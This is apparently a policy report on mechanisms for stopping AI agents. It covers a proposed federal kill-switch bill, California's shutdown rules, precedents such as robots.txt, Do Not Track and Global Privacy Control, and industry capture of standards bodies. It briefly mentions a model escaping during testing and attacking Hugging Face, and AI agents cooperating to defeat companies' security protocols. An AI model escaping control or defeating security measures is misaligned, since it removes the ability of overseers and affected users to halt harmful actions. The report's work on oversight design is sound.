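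The definition is narrow in that it excludes red-teaming and other structured testing. The bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. If OpenAI was testing its model when the model escaped, a court would have to decide whether the attack on Hugging Face still counted as part of a test. The sponsors should settle this in the bill's text, since they say the bill addresses this incident.

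A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the government would then verify. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for violating the Act and $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. For a company with the minimum $500 million in revenue, 25 days of penalties at the higher rate would equal a year's revenue.

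The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and a failure to respond would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. An order could require the company to suspend a single account, but under the bill only the company, not the account holder, could challenge the order.

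The two sponsors, one from each party, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### California and the United Kingdom

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement. The state's later law on advanced models, SB 53, was less strict. According to a California State Assembly analysis of a 2025 draft, developers would have to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but would not have to maintain that ability.

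Newsom returned to the idea in September 2026, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) referred to AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat AI companies' security protocols. The order led to recommendations on 18 November, with advice from a panel of four experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that companies should develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and that the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

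According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. This trigger is more cautious than the federal bill's because the company gets the first chance to act. California would go further in other respects. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, and would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, compared with 15 days under the federal bill. The state would also set its own safety standards, with reference to national and international ones. None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

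Hale (2026) reported in September, in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, that the British government has rejected calls for a kill switch. The headline quotes a remark about super intelligences "created in the US". A British order could cut off access to such a model within Britain, but it could not easily stop the model from running on American servers for everyone else.

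### Who may order a stop

A standard has to distinguish between these powers, because a stop message that doesn't show whose authority it carries could mislead every recipient. The table suggests one way to divide the powers for the vendors' agents, though existing law settles only parts of that division.

| Who orders the stop | What it should cover | Proof of authority | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
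| The user, such as the employee | The user's own tasks, including delegated ones | A login to the client | The user, or the firm |
| The deployer, such as the firm | All the firm's agents | An administrator's login | The firm |
| The agent's vendor or the model's developer | One customer's access, or the whole service | The company's internal approval, preferably by two people | The same company |
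| The state | What the law allows, through the company that receives the order | A signed order that the company confirms with the issuing agency | The agency or a court |

The last column matters because several stops can apply at once. Suppose the employee stops the payments agent at 14:00 and the model's developer suspends the model at 14:05. If the employee resets the first stop at 14:30, the agent must remain off. Each stop should therefore have its own number and release conditions, and the agent should be able to start only when every stop has been released.

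The AI Kill Switch Act sets no method for authenticating an order. Weak proof is enough for the employee's stop. But if a forged government order halted a model that 10,000 firms use, and each firm lost €200 of work, they would lose €2 million in total. The agency could publish a public key in advance and sign each order. The signature would cover the order's number, the model's name, the required measure and the time it takes effect. The company would check the signature and then call the agency on a phone number it already had, in case someone had stolen the key.

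A government's shutdown order should go to people at the company, not directly to agents. The bill takes this approach, since the company carries out the order with its own controls. This gives someone time to ask whether the shutdown would interrupt a hospital or a power grid, and agents would not need to recognise every government's signature.

A common protocol would still be useful after the company has acted. The bill would require the company to notify each operator and user as far as practicable, but when work is delegated, the company may not know who the users are. B's software could pass on a notice that the model had stopped because of a government order. A's client could then show the employee that the €4,800 payment had not gone out and that trying again would not help.

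### Models that anyone can download

All these orders depend on someone controlling the running model. A developer that publishes a model's weights can shut down the copies on its own servers, but it can't stop a copy that vendor B has already downloaded.

The AI Kill Switch Act deals with downloadable models only indirectly. It requires the Secretary to consider how developers make weights available when updating the definitions of who and what the Act covers. A company that hosts somebody else's model could come under the Act, because the definition includes anyone who operates a covered system and offers it to others, but only if the company earned at least $500 million from that system. If 50 companies each earned $20 million from the same model, none would be covered, even though they earned $1 billion together. People who run the model privately would be exempt, and a host abroad might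 ignore an order issued under the Act.

The duties in Article 14 are easier to meet with a downloaded model, because they apply to the system that someone builds around the model. If vendor A's recruitment agent uses a downloaded model, A must still provide a stop, but it can do so in its own software without the model developer's help. The token issuer and the bank can also refuse the payments agent, whatever model it runs on. These controls don't help against someone who runs a downloaded model with stolen credentials and doesn't want to stop it. In that case, the authorities would have to find whoever owns the computers and order a shutdown.

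## Getting vendors to honour the signal

Even when a company controls the agent, it may ignore a stop message, or save money by never building support for stop messages. Website owners and internet users have sent machine-readable requests to companies since the 1990s, often to ones that earn more by ignoring them. Four of these signals have existed long enough to compare.

### Robots.txt and AI crawlers

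Robots.txt is a text file that lists the pages a website's owner wants crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) to leave alone. Martijn Koster devised the method in 1994. It remained an informal convention among crawler operators until 2022, when *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, made it an IETF standard. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* found a valid file on 75.8% of 11,100 leading sites. But the file doesn't block anything, and the server will normally supply a forbidden page if a crawler requests it.

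Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested compliance by putting a stricter robots.txt file on a busy university website every two weeks. On average, bots complied 61.8% of the time with a request to wait 30 seconds between pages, 31.4% with a limit to one part of the site, and 26.1% with a request to stay away completely. The first figure overstates the effect of the request, because many bots were already keeping to that pace.

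Compliance varied widely between companies. Under the strictest robots.txt file, OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, which collect training data, complied fully. So did ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages to answer ChatGPT users' questions. Apple had promised to respect robots.txt, but Applebot's compliance score was only 4.3%. Impostors may account for some violations, since an operator can give a bot any name.

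Later figures are worse. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reports that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, four times the earlier share. Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren't slowing web scraping* reports that the share had reached 30% by the fourth quarter, and 42% for ChatGPT-User. TollBit sells bot monitoring and content licensing, so it benefits if publishers are alarmed.

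In December 2025, OpenAI removed from its documentation the statement that ChatGPT-User follows robots.txt (PPC Land, 2026). OpenAI says the rules may not apply when a person has asked for the page. Google and Perplexity treat their own user-triggered bots similarly, while Anthropic says all its bots respect the file. The dispute is about whether an agent working for a person counts as a crawler, and under a voluntary standard each company can decide that for itself.

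Some site owners no longer rely on bot operators to comply voluntarily. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, blocks unverified bots by default and withdraws verified status from bots that abuse its signals about permitted use. It can enforce this because requests to those sites pass through its network, just as a bank can refuse unapproved payments because they pass through its systems.

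### Do Not Track

Do Not Track (DNT) was a browser setting that added the user's tracking preference to every web request. Microsoft and Apple built it into their browsers in spring 2011, and Google followed in November 2012, according to LWN. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, formed a working group in September 2011 to specify the signal and how websites should respond to it.

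The group could not agree on what "tracking" meant. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting records of people's browsing, while advertisers wanted to keep collecting data and limit how they used it. In July 2013 the group rejected a proposal from the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body. The proposal would have limited companies' ability to keep the exact web addresses a person visited, but let them keep recording presumed interests such as travel, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2013). The alliance left that September, saying in a letter printed by AdExchanger that it no longer believed the group could produce a workable solution.

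Browser defaults caused a separate dispute. In May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal unless the user turned it off. Advertisers argued that this expressed Microsoft's preference rather than the user's, and the Digital Advertising Alliance told its members they did not have to honour it. Roy Fielding, an editor of the Do Not Track specification, changed the default settings of Apache, a widely used web server, to discard the signal when it came from that browser. Microsoft dropped the default in 2015. The advertisers had a point, because leaving a default alone is not much of a choice, but few users had chosen to be tracked either.

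The group closed on 17 January 2019, citing insufficient deployment, according to W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group*. Every major browser had offered the setting by then, so the shortfall was mostly among websites, which could read the signal and lawfully ignore it.

### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is technically almost the same signal. The browser adds the line `Sec-GPC: 1` to its requests, and a site must treat any other value as if the line were absent. *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the legal right came first this time. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 let residents tell a business not to sell their personal information, and researchers, browser makers and publishers then designed a signal for exercising that right. They proposed it to the W3C in April 2020, and California has required businesses to honour it since January 2021.

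The state's rules also address some of the questions that caused DNT to fail. Under *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), a draft revision by the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), the signal overrides a conflicting setting on the website, though the business may ask the user to make an exception. If a known customer later visits from a device that doesn't send the signal, the business may not treat the missing signal as consent. Since January 2026, businesses have also had to display whether they have processed the request. Grigsby's *GPC Opt Out* (2026) found that many cookie banners display this status in a very confusing way.

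Enforcement began with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, which agreed in 2022 to pay $1.2 million. The California Attorney General alleged that Sephora had sold customers' data without telling them and had failed to process their Global Privacy Control (GPC) signals. The state argued that a business must treat the signal like a click on its "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link.

Later cases show how companies can honour a signal only partly. Disney, which paid $2.75 million in February 2026, had applied the signal only to the device that sent it, even when the customer was logged in, according to Koley Jessen's *Lessons for Businesses From 2026's First California Privacy Enforcement Actions*. CalPrivacy also found that Ford had acted unlawfully by requiring people to confirm their identity before processing an opt-out, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Pushes Companies to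 Bolster Data Sharing Opt Outs*. HEM's requirement of a written safety reason before a session can end would add similar friction.

In November 2026 the agency fined the delivery company FedEx $2.975 million in a case that partly concerned ignored signals. CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026) says FedEx must also test its opt-outs every quarter. A week later, CalPrivacy published *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026), which also covers the clothing retailer Filson. Filson was fined only $217,987 because it could not afford more, but it must stop selling data from people's devices to advertising technology companies until it can certify that it complies.

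Compliance has improved but is still poor. *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control* (2023) found that only 54 of 464 sites (12%) opted users out after receiving the signal. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later measured compliance more widely. It put compliance at 45% in April 2024, according to Reflectiz's *Over Half of Websites Don’t Respect User Privacy*.

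A March 2026 audit by the company webXray suggests little progress since then. It found that 55% of more than 7,000 popular sites set advertising cookies despite the signal, PPC Land reported. The three studies used different methods and samples, so they don't form a precise trend. WebXray sells its tool to lawyers who bring privacy cases, which gives it an interest in finding violations. *Exercising the CCPA Opt-out Right on Android* (2026) found the signal largely ineffective across 1,811 mobile apps.

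Part of the difficulty is that the browser's signal reaches only the website. The site's software has to translate it into another format for downstream advertising companies, much as B's software would have to turn A's stop into a message the bank can process.

Browsers can be an obstacle too. When California passed its Opt Me Out Act in October 2025, only Firefox and a few smaller browsers offered GPC as a built-in setting, according to TrueVault. Google, which makes the most popular browser, earns most of its money from advertising. The Act requires every browser to offer such a signal from 1 January 2027. It also protects browser makers from liability if a website ignores the signal, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

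California is still refining its requirements for businesses that receive a signal. On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) opened a consultation on rules that would recognise GPC by name and require businesses to honour a signal before loading tracking technology. Comments are due by 20 January 2027.

### Cookie consent in Europe

The Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF) is the closest of the four precedents to a standard approval message. IAB Europe, a trade association for digital advertising, launched it in 2018. A website uses software from a consent-banner supplier to ask visitors whether advertising companies may use their data. The software encodes the answer in a piece of text called the TC String, which hundreds of companies can read to check whether they have consent.

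They all use the same format, but the suppliers and websites decide how to ask for consent. Midas Nouwens and colleagues' *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) examined 680 consent banners from the five most popular suppliers on leading websites in the UK. Only 11.8% met three minimum conditions: explicit consent, refusing as easy as accepting, and no pre-ticked boxes. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject all" button from the first screen raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points.

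Consent records were also unreliable. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) found 141 websites that recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything, and 27 that recorded it after the visitor had refused. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula et al., 2024) covered about 97,000 websites and estimated that 65.4% of those with a reject option probably collected data after a refusal.

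Withdrawing consent often fails because third parties are not told, and the same could happen in a chain of agents. Gayatri Priyadarsini Kancherla and colleagues' *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either* (2025) checked 281 websites that used the TCF. On 101 of them, third parties that had received the original consent were never told that the visitor had withdrawn it. Similarly, if the firm withdrew consent from A's agent and A's software did not pass that on, B's agent would not receive the withdrawal.

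Regulators took years to act. In February 2022, Belgium's data protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 after finding that the framework did not obtain valid consent and had inadequate safeguards against falsified strings. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that a TC String can be personal data and that IAB Europe can share responsibility for it with its members. In May 2025 a Brussels court annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds but confirmed the fine. The court held IAB Europe jointly responsible for processing the strings, but not for what advertising companies did with people's data afterwards. An organisation that sets binding rules for a common approval record could face the same responsibility.

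### What makes companies comply

Vendors seem most likely to honour the signal when its meaning is precise, the receiver has a duty to honour it, outsiders can detect breaches, and the sender's interests match the user's.

| | Robots.txt | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control | TCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise meaning | Mostly, but companies dispute whether it covers agents fetching a page for a user | No | Yes, because it invokes a defined legal right | Yes for the string, less so for the question on the screen |
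| Duty on the receiver | None in the standard | None | Yes, in about a dozen US states | Yes, under EU data protection law |
| Detectable breaches | Partly, from a site's own logs | Rarely, because companies use the data out of sight | Often, from cookies and network traffic | Often, by comparing the string with the visitor's choice |
| Who sends the signal | The site's owner | The browser | The browser or an add-on | A supplier that the website pays |
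| Outcome | Uneven compliance, worse among AI bots | Abandoned in 2019 | Perhaps half of websites comply | Very wide use, with unreliable consent |

The TCF shows that a legal duty isn't enough if the software that collects users' answers serves the company that wants them to consent. GPC has the best record of the four, but even that record would be unacceptable for a stop button.

A stop message should leave B little room for interpretation. "Start no new payments, pass this on and report what has already gone out" is much harder to evade than "stop". The message's defined meaning also has to cover who or what sent it. Otherwise, B could argue that a stop from A's automatic monitor does not express a person's wishes, as advertisers argued about Internet Explorer's default Do Not Track setting. The standard should require B to obey automatic stops from an authorised monitor, since a mistaken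 stop usually only causes a delay. Approvals need the opposite rule, so that software can never give approval on a person's behalf through a preset box or other default.

The duty to stop has to pass to whoever takes on the work. Hertz's regulator said that companies must pass people's choices along and cannot shift responsibility to others. In the invoice example, A would have to forward the employee's stop and B would have to act on it. Article 14 of the AI Act probably imposes neither duty here, so both would have to come from contracts or a new law. If the duty exists only in some places, companies may also comply selectively. Wyden, a US senator, complained to state attorneys general that some companies honour GPC only for visitors they believe are in states that require it. A vendor could similarly offer its full stop only to customers in the EU.

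Detection affects whether compliance pays. Suppose a proper stop would cost B $200,000 to build and maintain, and the fine for not having one would be $1.55 million, as it was for Hertz. If B cared only about the money, it would comply when the chance of a fine exceeded 200,000 ÷ 1,550,000, or about 13%. A test that anyone can run raises that chance. Researchers can check GPC by visiting a site with the signal on and watching what it does. For agents, a conformance test with a simulated bank would serve the same purpose.

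A statement from B that it supports stops is much weaker evidence. Websites can publish a file to announce that they know about GPC, but the file is not a declaration that they comply with it.

Approvals are easier to enforce than stops. If the bank requires a signature, a vendor gains nothing by skipping the approval step, though someone still has to persuade the bank to require one. Stops depend more on B's cooperation, for example when the emails to be stopped are waiting in B's own outbox.

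The sender's interests matter because A designs the screen that holds the stop button. If A charges by usage or earns a commission on purchases, it profits from hiding the button, just as a website profits from hiding its "reject" button. An open protocol would let the firm use a supervision console from a company that doesn't sell agents. California chose to require the setting in every browser, including those made by companies that sell advertising. A rule for agents would similarly have to require vendors to accept stops from consoles they did not make.

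### Where agents differ from websites

With cookies, the browser, the website and the advertiser usually belong to different companies, and each can observe some of what the others do. An agent vendor often controls both the software that sends a stop signal and the software that receives it. Anthropic, for example, makes Claude Code's client, harness and model, so a stop signal doesn't have to pass through anyone else's software. The vendor can make such a stop reliable without a common protocol. But an outsider has fewer places from which to check whether it works, and the user may have only the vendor's log as evidence.

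The commercial incentives are also better. A visitor to a free website pays nothing, and the site earns more if it ignores the visitor's choice. The firm pays for its purchasing agent and can cancel the contract if the agent pays out €4,800 after someone pressed stop. The firm may notice that loss the same day, whereas few people ever find out that a website sold their data. Vendors will therefore probably comply with stops more often than websites do with GPC.

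That argument is strongest for vendor A, whose customer is the firm. A's agent may have chosen vendor B, in which case B has less reason to care what the firm thinks. A free shopping assistant that lives on commissions would have incentives closer to those of an advertising-funded website. Paying customers also don't represent everyone an agent affects. The people who receive 300 unwanted emails have no contract with either vendor.

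### Procurement, insurance and certification

A firm that buys agents can use the contract to require a working stop. The contract can set a time limit, reserve the firm's right to run a conformance test and require the vendor to impose the same terms on any agent it delegates to. This is quicker than legislation, and the two sides can update the technical details at each renewal.

Large buyers can influence a whole market this way. Section 508, a US law, requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, and vendors commonly publish accessibility reports to win their business. Vendors usually write these reports themselves, however, so a buyer of agents should ask for independent test results. A small firm usually lacks the bargaining power to do this and has to accept the vendor's standard terms.

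Insurance puts pressure on the firm as well as the vendor. An insurer can refuse cover unless the stop exists and the firm keeps it switched on. Cyber insurers have done this with multi-factor login, which requires something beyond a password. In 2022 the US insurer Travelers sued to cancel a customer's policy because the customer had misstated its use of such logins, and the two sides then agreed to the cancellation. Insurers don't yet have enough comparable records of agent-related losses to know whether a stop that takes 5 seconds deserves a lower premium than one that takes 35. They also have little reason to care about harm that leads to no claim.

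Certification would help small buyers most, because they can't test products themselves. Its value depends on the certifier's independence. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) found that websites that paid TRUSTe for a privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe's lax standards attracted the sites that most needed a seal to appear trustworthy. More recently, Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* described Google-certified consent banners that failed to block Google's own cookies after an opt-out. A certificate that a product honours stop signals should come from a tester that can fail a large customer's product, and it should lapse when the product changes significantly.

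Payment companies can also change who pays for a loss. In October 2015 the main US card networks made shops without chip readers liable for most counterfeit-card fraud that a reader would have prevented. No law required shops to upgrade, but many did, and Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops with chip readers fell by more than three quarters within four years. A bank's terms could similarly make vendor B liable for the €4,800 if its agent went ahead with the payment after receiving a valid stop. B would then have a reason to build the feature even if no regulator tested it. No bank or card network is involved when an agent emails the wrong customers, so the duty to honour a stop would have to come from a contract or the law in that case.

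## Choosing who writes and owns the standard

A contract that requires vendor B to honour a standard stop request protects the firm only as well as the standard defines "stop". If the definition lets B acknowledge the request and carry on, as MCP's rules for tasks now do, the contract doesn't guarantee that B's agent will stop. Vendors would bear most of the cost of a stricter definition, and they also employ many of the people who write standards.

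### The venues

The IETF, where CHEQ and HEM began as individual drafts, has no members. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list for free, and participants speak for themselves, not for their employers. Groups decide by rough consensus, as judged by a chair, rather than by vote. The group must address every objection but doesn't have to satisfy every objector.

W3C's members are organisations. Large companies pay tens of thousands of dollars a year, and small ones pay a few thousand. Chairs can also invite outside experts, who pay nothing.

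ISO and IEC work through national standards bodies, as do CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies writing the standards for the AI Act. To influence a standard, someone from the firm in the invoice example would have to join a national committee, often for a fee, and persuade it to adopt a position before the countries vote.

NIST acts as a convenor, holding technical meetings and looking for gaps in existing standards. Its programme also aims at "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", which won't help NIST win support for its texts in Europe or China.

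The table also includes the Agentic AI Foundation, which holds MCP and A2A. The six-year European average comes from The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Most of the other durations are approximate.

| Venue | Who can take part | How it decides | Patents | Free to read | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Anyone, free by email | Rough consensus | Participants disclose their own relevant patents but may charge for them | Yes, including drafts | Two to four years |
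| W3C | Paying members and invited experts | Consensus, with a members' vote on some appeals | Free licence from everyone in the working group | Yes, including drafts | Three years or more |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Anyone can propose a change to MCP, but board seats cost money | Maintainers decide the text, and the board decides budgets and new projects | Free licence from contributors | Yes, including drafts | Six months per MCP revision |
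| ISO/IEC | Experts appointed by national bodies | One vote per country | Holders may charge "reasonable" royalties | Usually not | About three years |
| CEN-CENELEC | Experts appointed by European national bodies | National votes, weighted by population | Holders may charge "reasonable" royalties | Only some, after a court ruling | Six years on average |
| NIST | Anyone can comment, free | The agency decides | No general licence | Yes | One to two years |

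The patent column matters because a patent holder can restrict who implements a standard, even if anyone can read it. In 2001, W3C considered letting members charge reasonable royalties on patents in web standards. Many free software developers objected, because software that anyone may copy brings in no sales revenue to pay royalties. Since 2004, W3C has required every organisation in a working group to license its essential patents free of charge. An organisation can exclude a particular patent, but normally has to name it within 150 days of the first public draft.

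MCP's patent terms are narrower. The project has been moving to the Apache 2.0 licence, under which contributors license the patents that cover their own contributions. A company that attends the meetings but contributes nothing makes no commitment to license its patents.

Even a small royalty on approval requests would matter. At one cent per request, a firm would pay €24 for an employee who answers 60 requests an hour over a 40-hour week. The firm could afford that, but a developer who gives away a supervision console could not.

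### How capture works

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known explanation of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually gets the regulation it wants, because each of its firms gains a lot from a favourable rule while everyone else loses too little to fight it. He tested this partly by comparing limits on truck weights across American states in the early 1930s, and found that states where farmers owned more trucks tended to allow heavier trucks.

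The same arithmetic applies to stopping an agent. Suppose a standard doesn't require agents to report which actions they had already taken when they were stopped. Four large vendors save €500,000 each, or €2 million in total, while 100,000 customers lose €40 each, or €4 million. If following the committee's work costs €20,000 a year, only the vendors have reason to send someone. The weaker rule therefore passes, even though customers lose twice as much as vendors save.

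Stigler wrote about governments, which an industry has to persuade. In a standards committee, the industry's own staff can write the text and shape it around a product they already sell. Microsoft's Office file format, which ISO and IEC approved in 2008, is a notorious example. An early version of about 6,000 pages included a setting, `autoSpaceLikeWord95`, that told other companies' software to space text as Word 95 did, but the document didn't explain how to do this. Before Sweden's vote on the format, a Microsoft employee offered business partners marketing support if they joined the national committee and backed it. Microsoft called this an individual's mistake. The Swedish body annulled the vote, officially because one company had voted twice.

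Compliance costs can also keep competitors out. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *Making digital regulation work*, expect the AI Act's standards to make it harder to enter the market, particularly for start-ups. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems, so he has an interest in how demanding those standards are. But the concern is reasonable, because a €100,000 certification is 10% of revenue for a vendor earning €1 million and 0.01% for one earning €1 billion.

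Large vendors may also want a standard that demands very little. If a harmonised standard is weak, its presumption of conformity can shield a company from liability for a product that works badly. If such a standard required only an acknowledgement within five seconds, vendor B could meet it while its mail agent kept sending rejection letters.

### The EU's AI standards committee

CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, does not publish a list of its participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) tried to compile one, mainly from LinkedIn profiles. It found 143 people described as participants by themselves or others. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and only 13 from civil society. More than half of the corporate representatives were from European companies,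 but most of those companies had one representative each, while Microsoft and IBM had four each.

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying. Its list of committee members is incomplete, since the Commission says the committee has more than 200 experts. The campaign group sees no reason to suspect bias in which members mention their committee work online. That seems optimistic, because consultants have more to gain from advertising such work than civil servants do.

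The European Commission cited a conflicting count in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. According to a questionnaire from the committee's own inclusiveness group, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. The two results may differ partly because an "independent" can be a consultant, whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted separately. Outsiders can't check this because the questionnaire results are on an internal platform.

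A headcount is a poor measure of influence. A member of one national committee anonymously told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Another expert, also anonymous, described seeing people from seven countries voice much the same opinion, then realising that they all had the same line manager. The public record shows that large firms can join several national committees, and that Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. A delegation head must present the national committee's agreed position, but still influences how the committee reaches it.

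The clearest dispute concerned ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, large technology firms pushed to use it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee edited both the international text and the corresponding European one. The Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable because it deals with risks to an organisation, whereas the Act deals with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

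So the firms lost, though the argument delayed the work by more than a year. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, also chairs the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness group. The evidence supports the claim that large firms have an outsized voice on the committee, but it doesn't show that they got the text they wanted.

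Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's oversight of this process. In a decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them, but urged the Commission to press for more transparency.

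### What money buys at the Agentic AI Foundation

Platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation each get a guaranteed seat on its governing board. They pay $350,000, or $370,000 if they are new to the Linux Foundation. There are eight Platinum memberships, and none is available. The founding holders were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, most of which sell agents, models or the services that run them. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect someone to a shared seat. A Silver member with fewer than 100 employees pays $5,000, plus a surcharge if it is new to the Linux Foundation. Approved charities, universities and public bodies can join free as Associates but have no vote.

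The Agentic AI Foundation had 190 members by May 2026 (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026). TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations* lists Consumer Reports among the new Associates, so at least one consumer group can follow the work. The foundation reserves no board seat for consumer groups, or for the firms and employees who supervise agents.

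MCP's maintainers, not the board, decide what goes into the specification. The board controls the budget, approves new projects and has appointed a technical committee. Under the rules MCP had when it joined, maintainers served as individuals, no company had a reserved place, and the lead maintainers could veto a change. David Soria Parra, who co-created MCP, is still one of the two leads. An override proposal therefore depends more on the support of a few engineers than on a paid board seat.

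Money still matters for testing, because the board decides what to fund. An earlier version of the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page offered Gold members early access to conformance programmes, but the current list of benefits does not include it. The foundation should not offer early access to a stop test, because a vendor that saw the test first could prepare its product, or argue for an easier test, before smaller rivals knew what was in it.

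### The W3C and copy protection

W3C's process is more open than most, but its members still approved the Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) standard over strong objections. EME lets a web page play copy-protected video through a decryption module in the browser. Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed it in 2012. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined W3C the next year to oppose it.

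The EFF later offered a compromise. W3C members would promise not to use laws against breaking copy protection to sue people who bypassed it for lawful purposes, such as finding security flaws or making video accessible to disabled people. W3C did not require this promise. Its director, Tim Berners-Lee, approved EME in July 2017, and the EFF forced the first appeal vote in W3C's history. Of the 185 members who voted, 108 supported publication, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. W3C published EME that September, and the EFF resigned.

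Supporters of EME made the serious argument that copy-protected video already existed in browser plug-ins and would continue with or without W3C. A public specification at least gave outsiders a chance to improve its security and privacy. But EME standardises only how a web page communicates with the decryption module, which companies such as Google own. In 2019 Samuel Maddock, who was building a small browser, reported that Google had refused him a licence for its module after he had waited for months.

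An approval standard could go wrong in the same way if the message format were open but the only phone app that banks accepted belonged to one vendor. The EFF's compromise would also suit agents. Vendors that want to claim support for the standard could promise not to sue researchers who test whether their stop controls work.

### Why vendors have to take part

The usual defence of industry's role is that nobody else knows enough. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission rejected conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups, because they would exclude the companies that make AI systems. Vendor B's engineers may be the only people who know whether a payment can be cancelled once it enters their queue, so a committee without them could easily require something impossible.

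Vendors can also ignore a standard they had no part in. For example, W3C planned to replace HTML, the language of web pages, with a stricter language, XHTML 2, which would not have worked with existing pages. Engineers from Apple, Mozilla and Opera disagreed and in 2004 set up their own group, WHATWG, to extend HTML instead. Browser makers followed WHATWG's work. W3C abandoned XHTML 2 in 2009 and in 2019 agreed to leave the HTML standard to WHATWG.

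This is a good reason to have vendors draft the messages, but a much weaker reason to let them choose the pass marks. Their engineers can explain why a stop takes 35 seconds. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the unwanted payments in that time would cost, and customers know at least as much about that as vendors do.

### Which safeguards would help

Free patent licences are the simplest safeguard and should be a condition of taking part. However, they don't affect the content of the standard, and the condition can't bind a patent holder who doesn't take part.

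The IETF requires at least two independent implementations that work together before it gives a specification its highest status, and W3C groups usually ask for two as well. This requirement exposes ambiguous wording. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) demonstrates an MCP approval for a database migration, in which the server signs the name of the database cluster and the script and rejects an answer after five minutes. The demonstration is useful, but it comes with its own client and a single server, so both could contain the same misreading of the specification and still work together. For stopping an agent, one of the two implementations should be a supervision console from an organisation that sells no agents, so that two large vendors can't satisfy the rule between themselves.

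Funded seats address the incentives behind capture by paying people to represent the customers who lose €40 each. The European Commission already funds four such organisations, with average yearly grants of €1.37 million to the consumer group ANEC, €1.65 million to Small Business Standards, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC. This money covers standards of every kind, not only AI. ETUC's Natalia Giorgi told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending the meetings and combining everyone's comments is a full-time job. The four organisations can speak but have no vote.

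The Agentic AI Foundation could afford something similar. Eight Platinum memberships at $350,000 bring in $2.8 million, and 5% of that, $140,000, would pay for roughly one full-time expert. The money should come from a common fund and be committed for several years at a time, so that no single vendor can withdraw it after an objection it dislikes.

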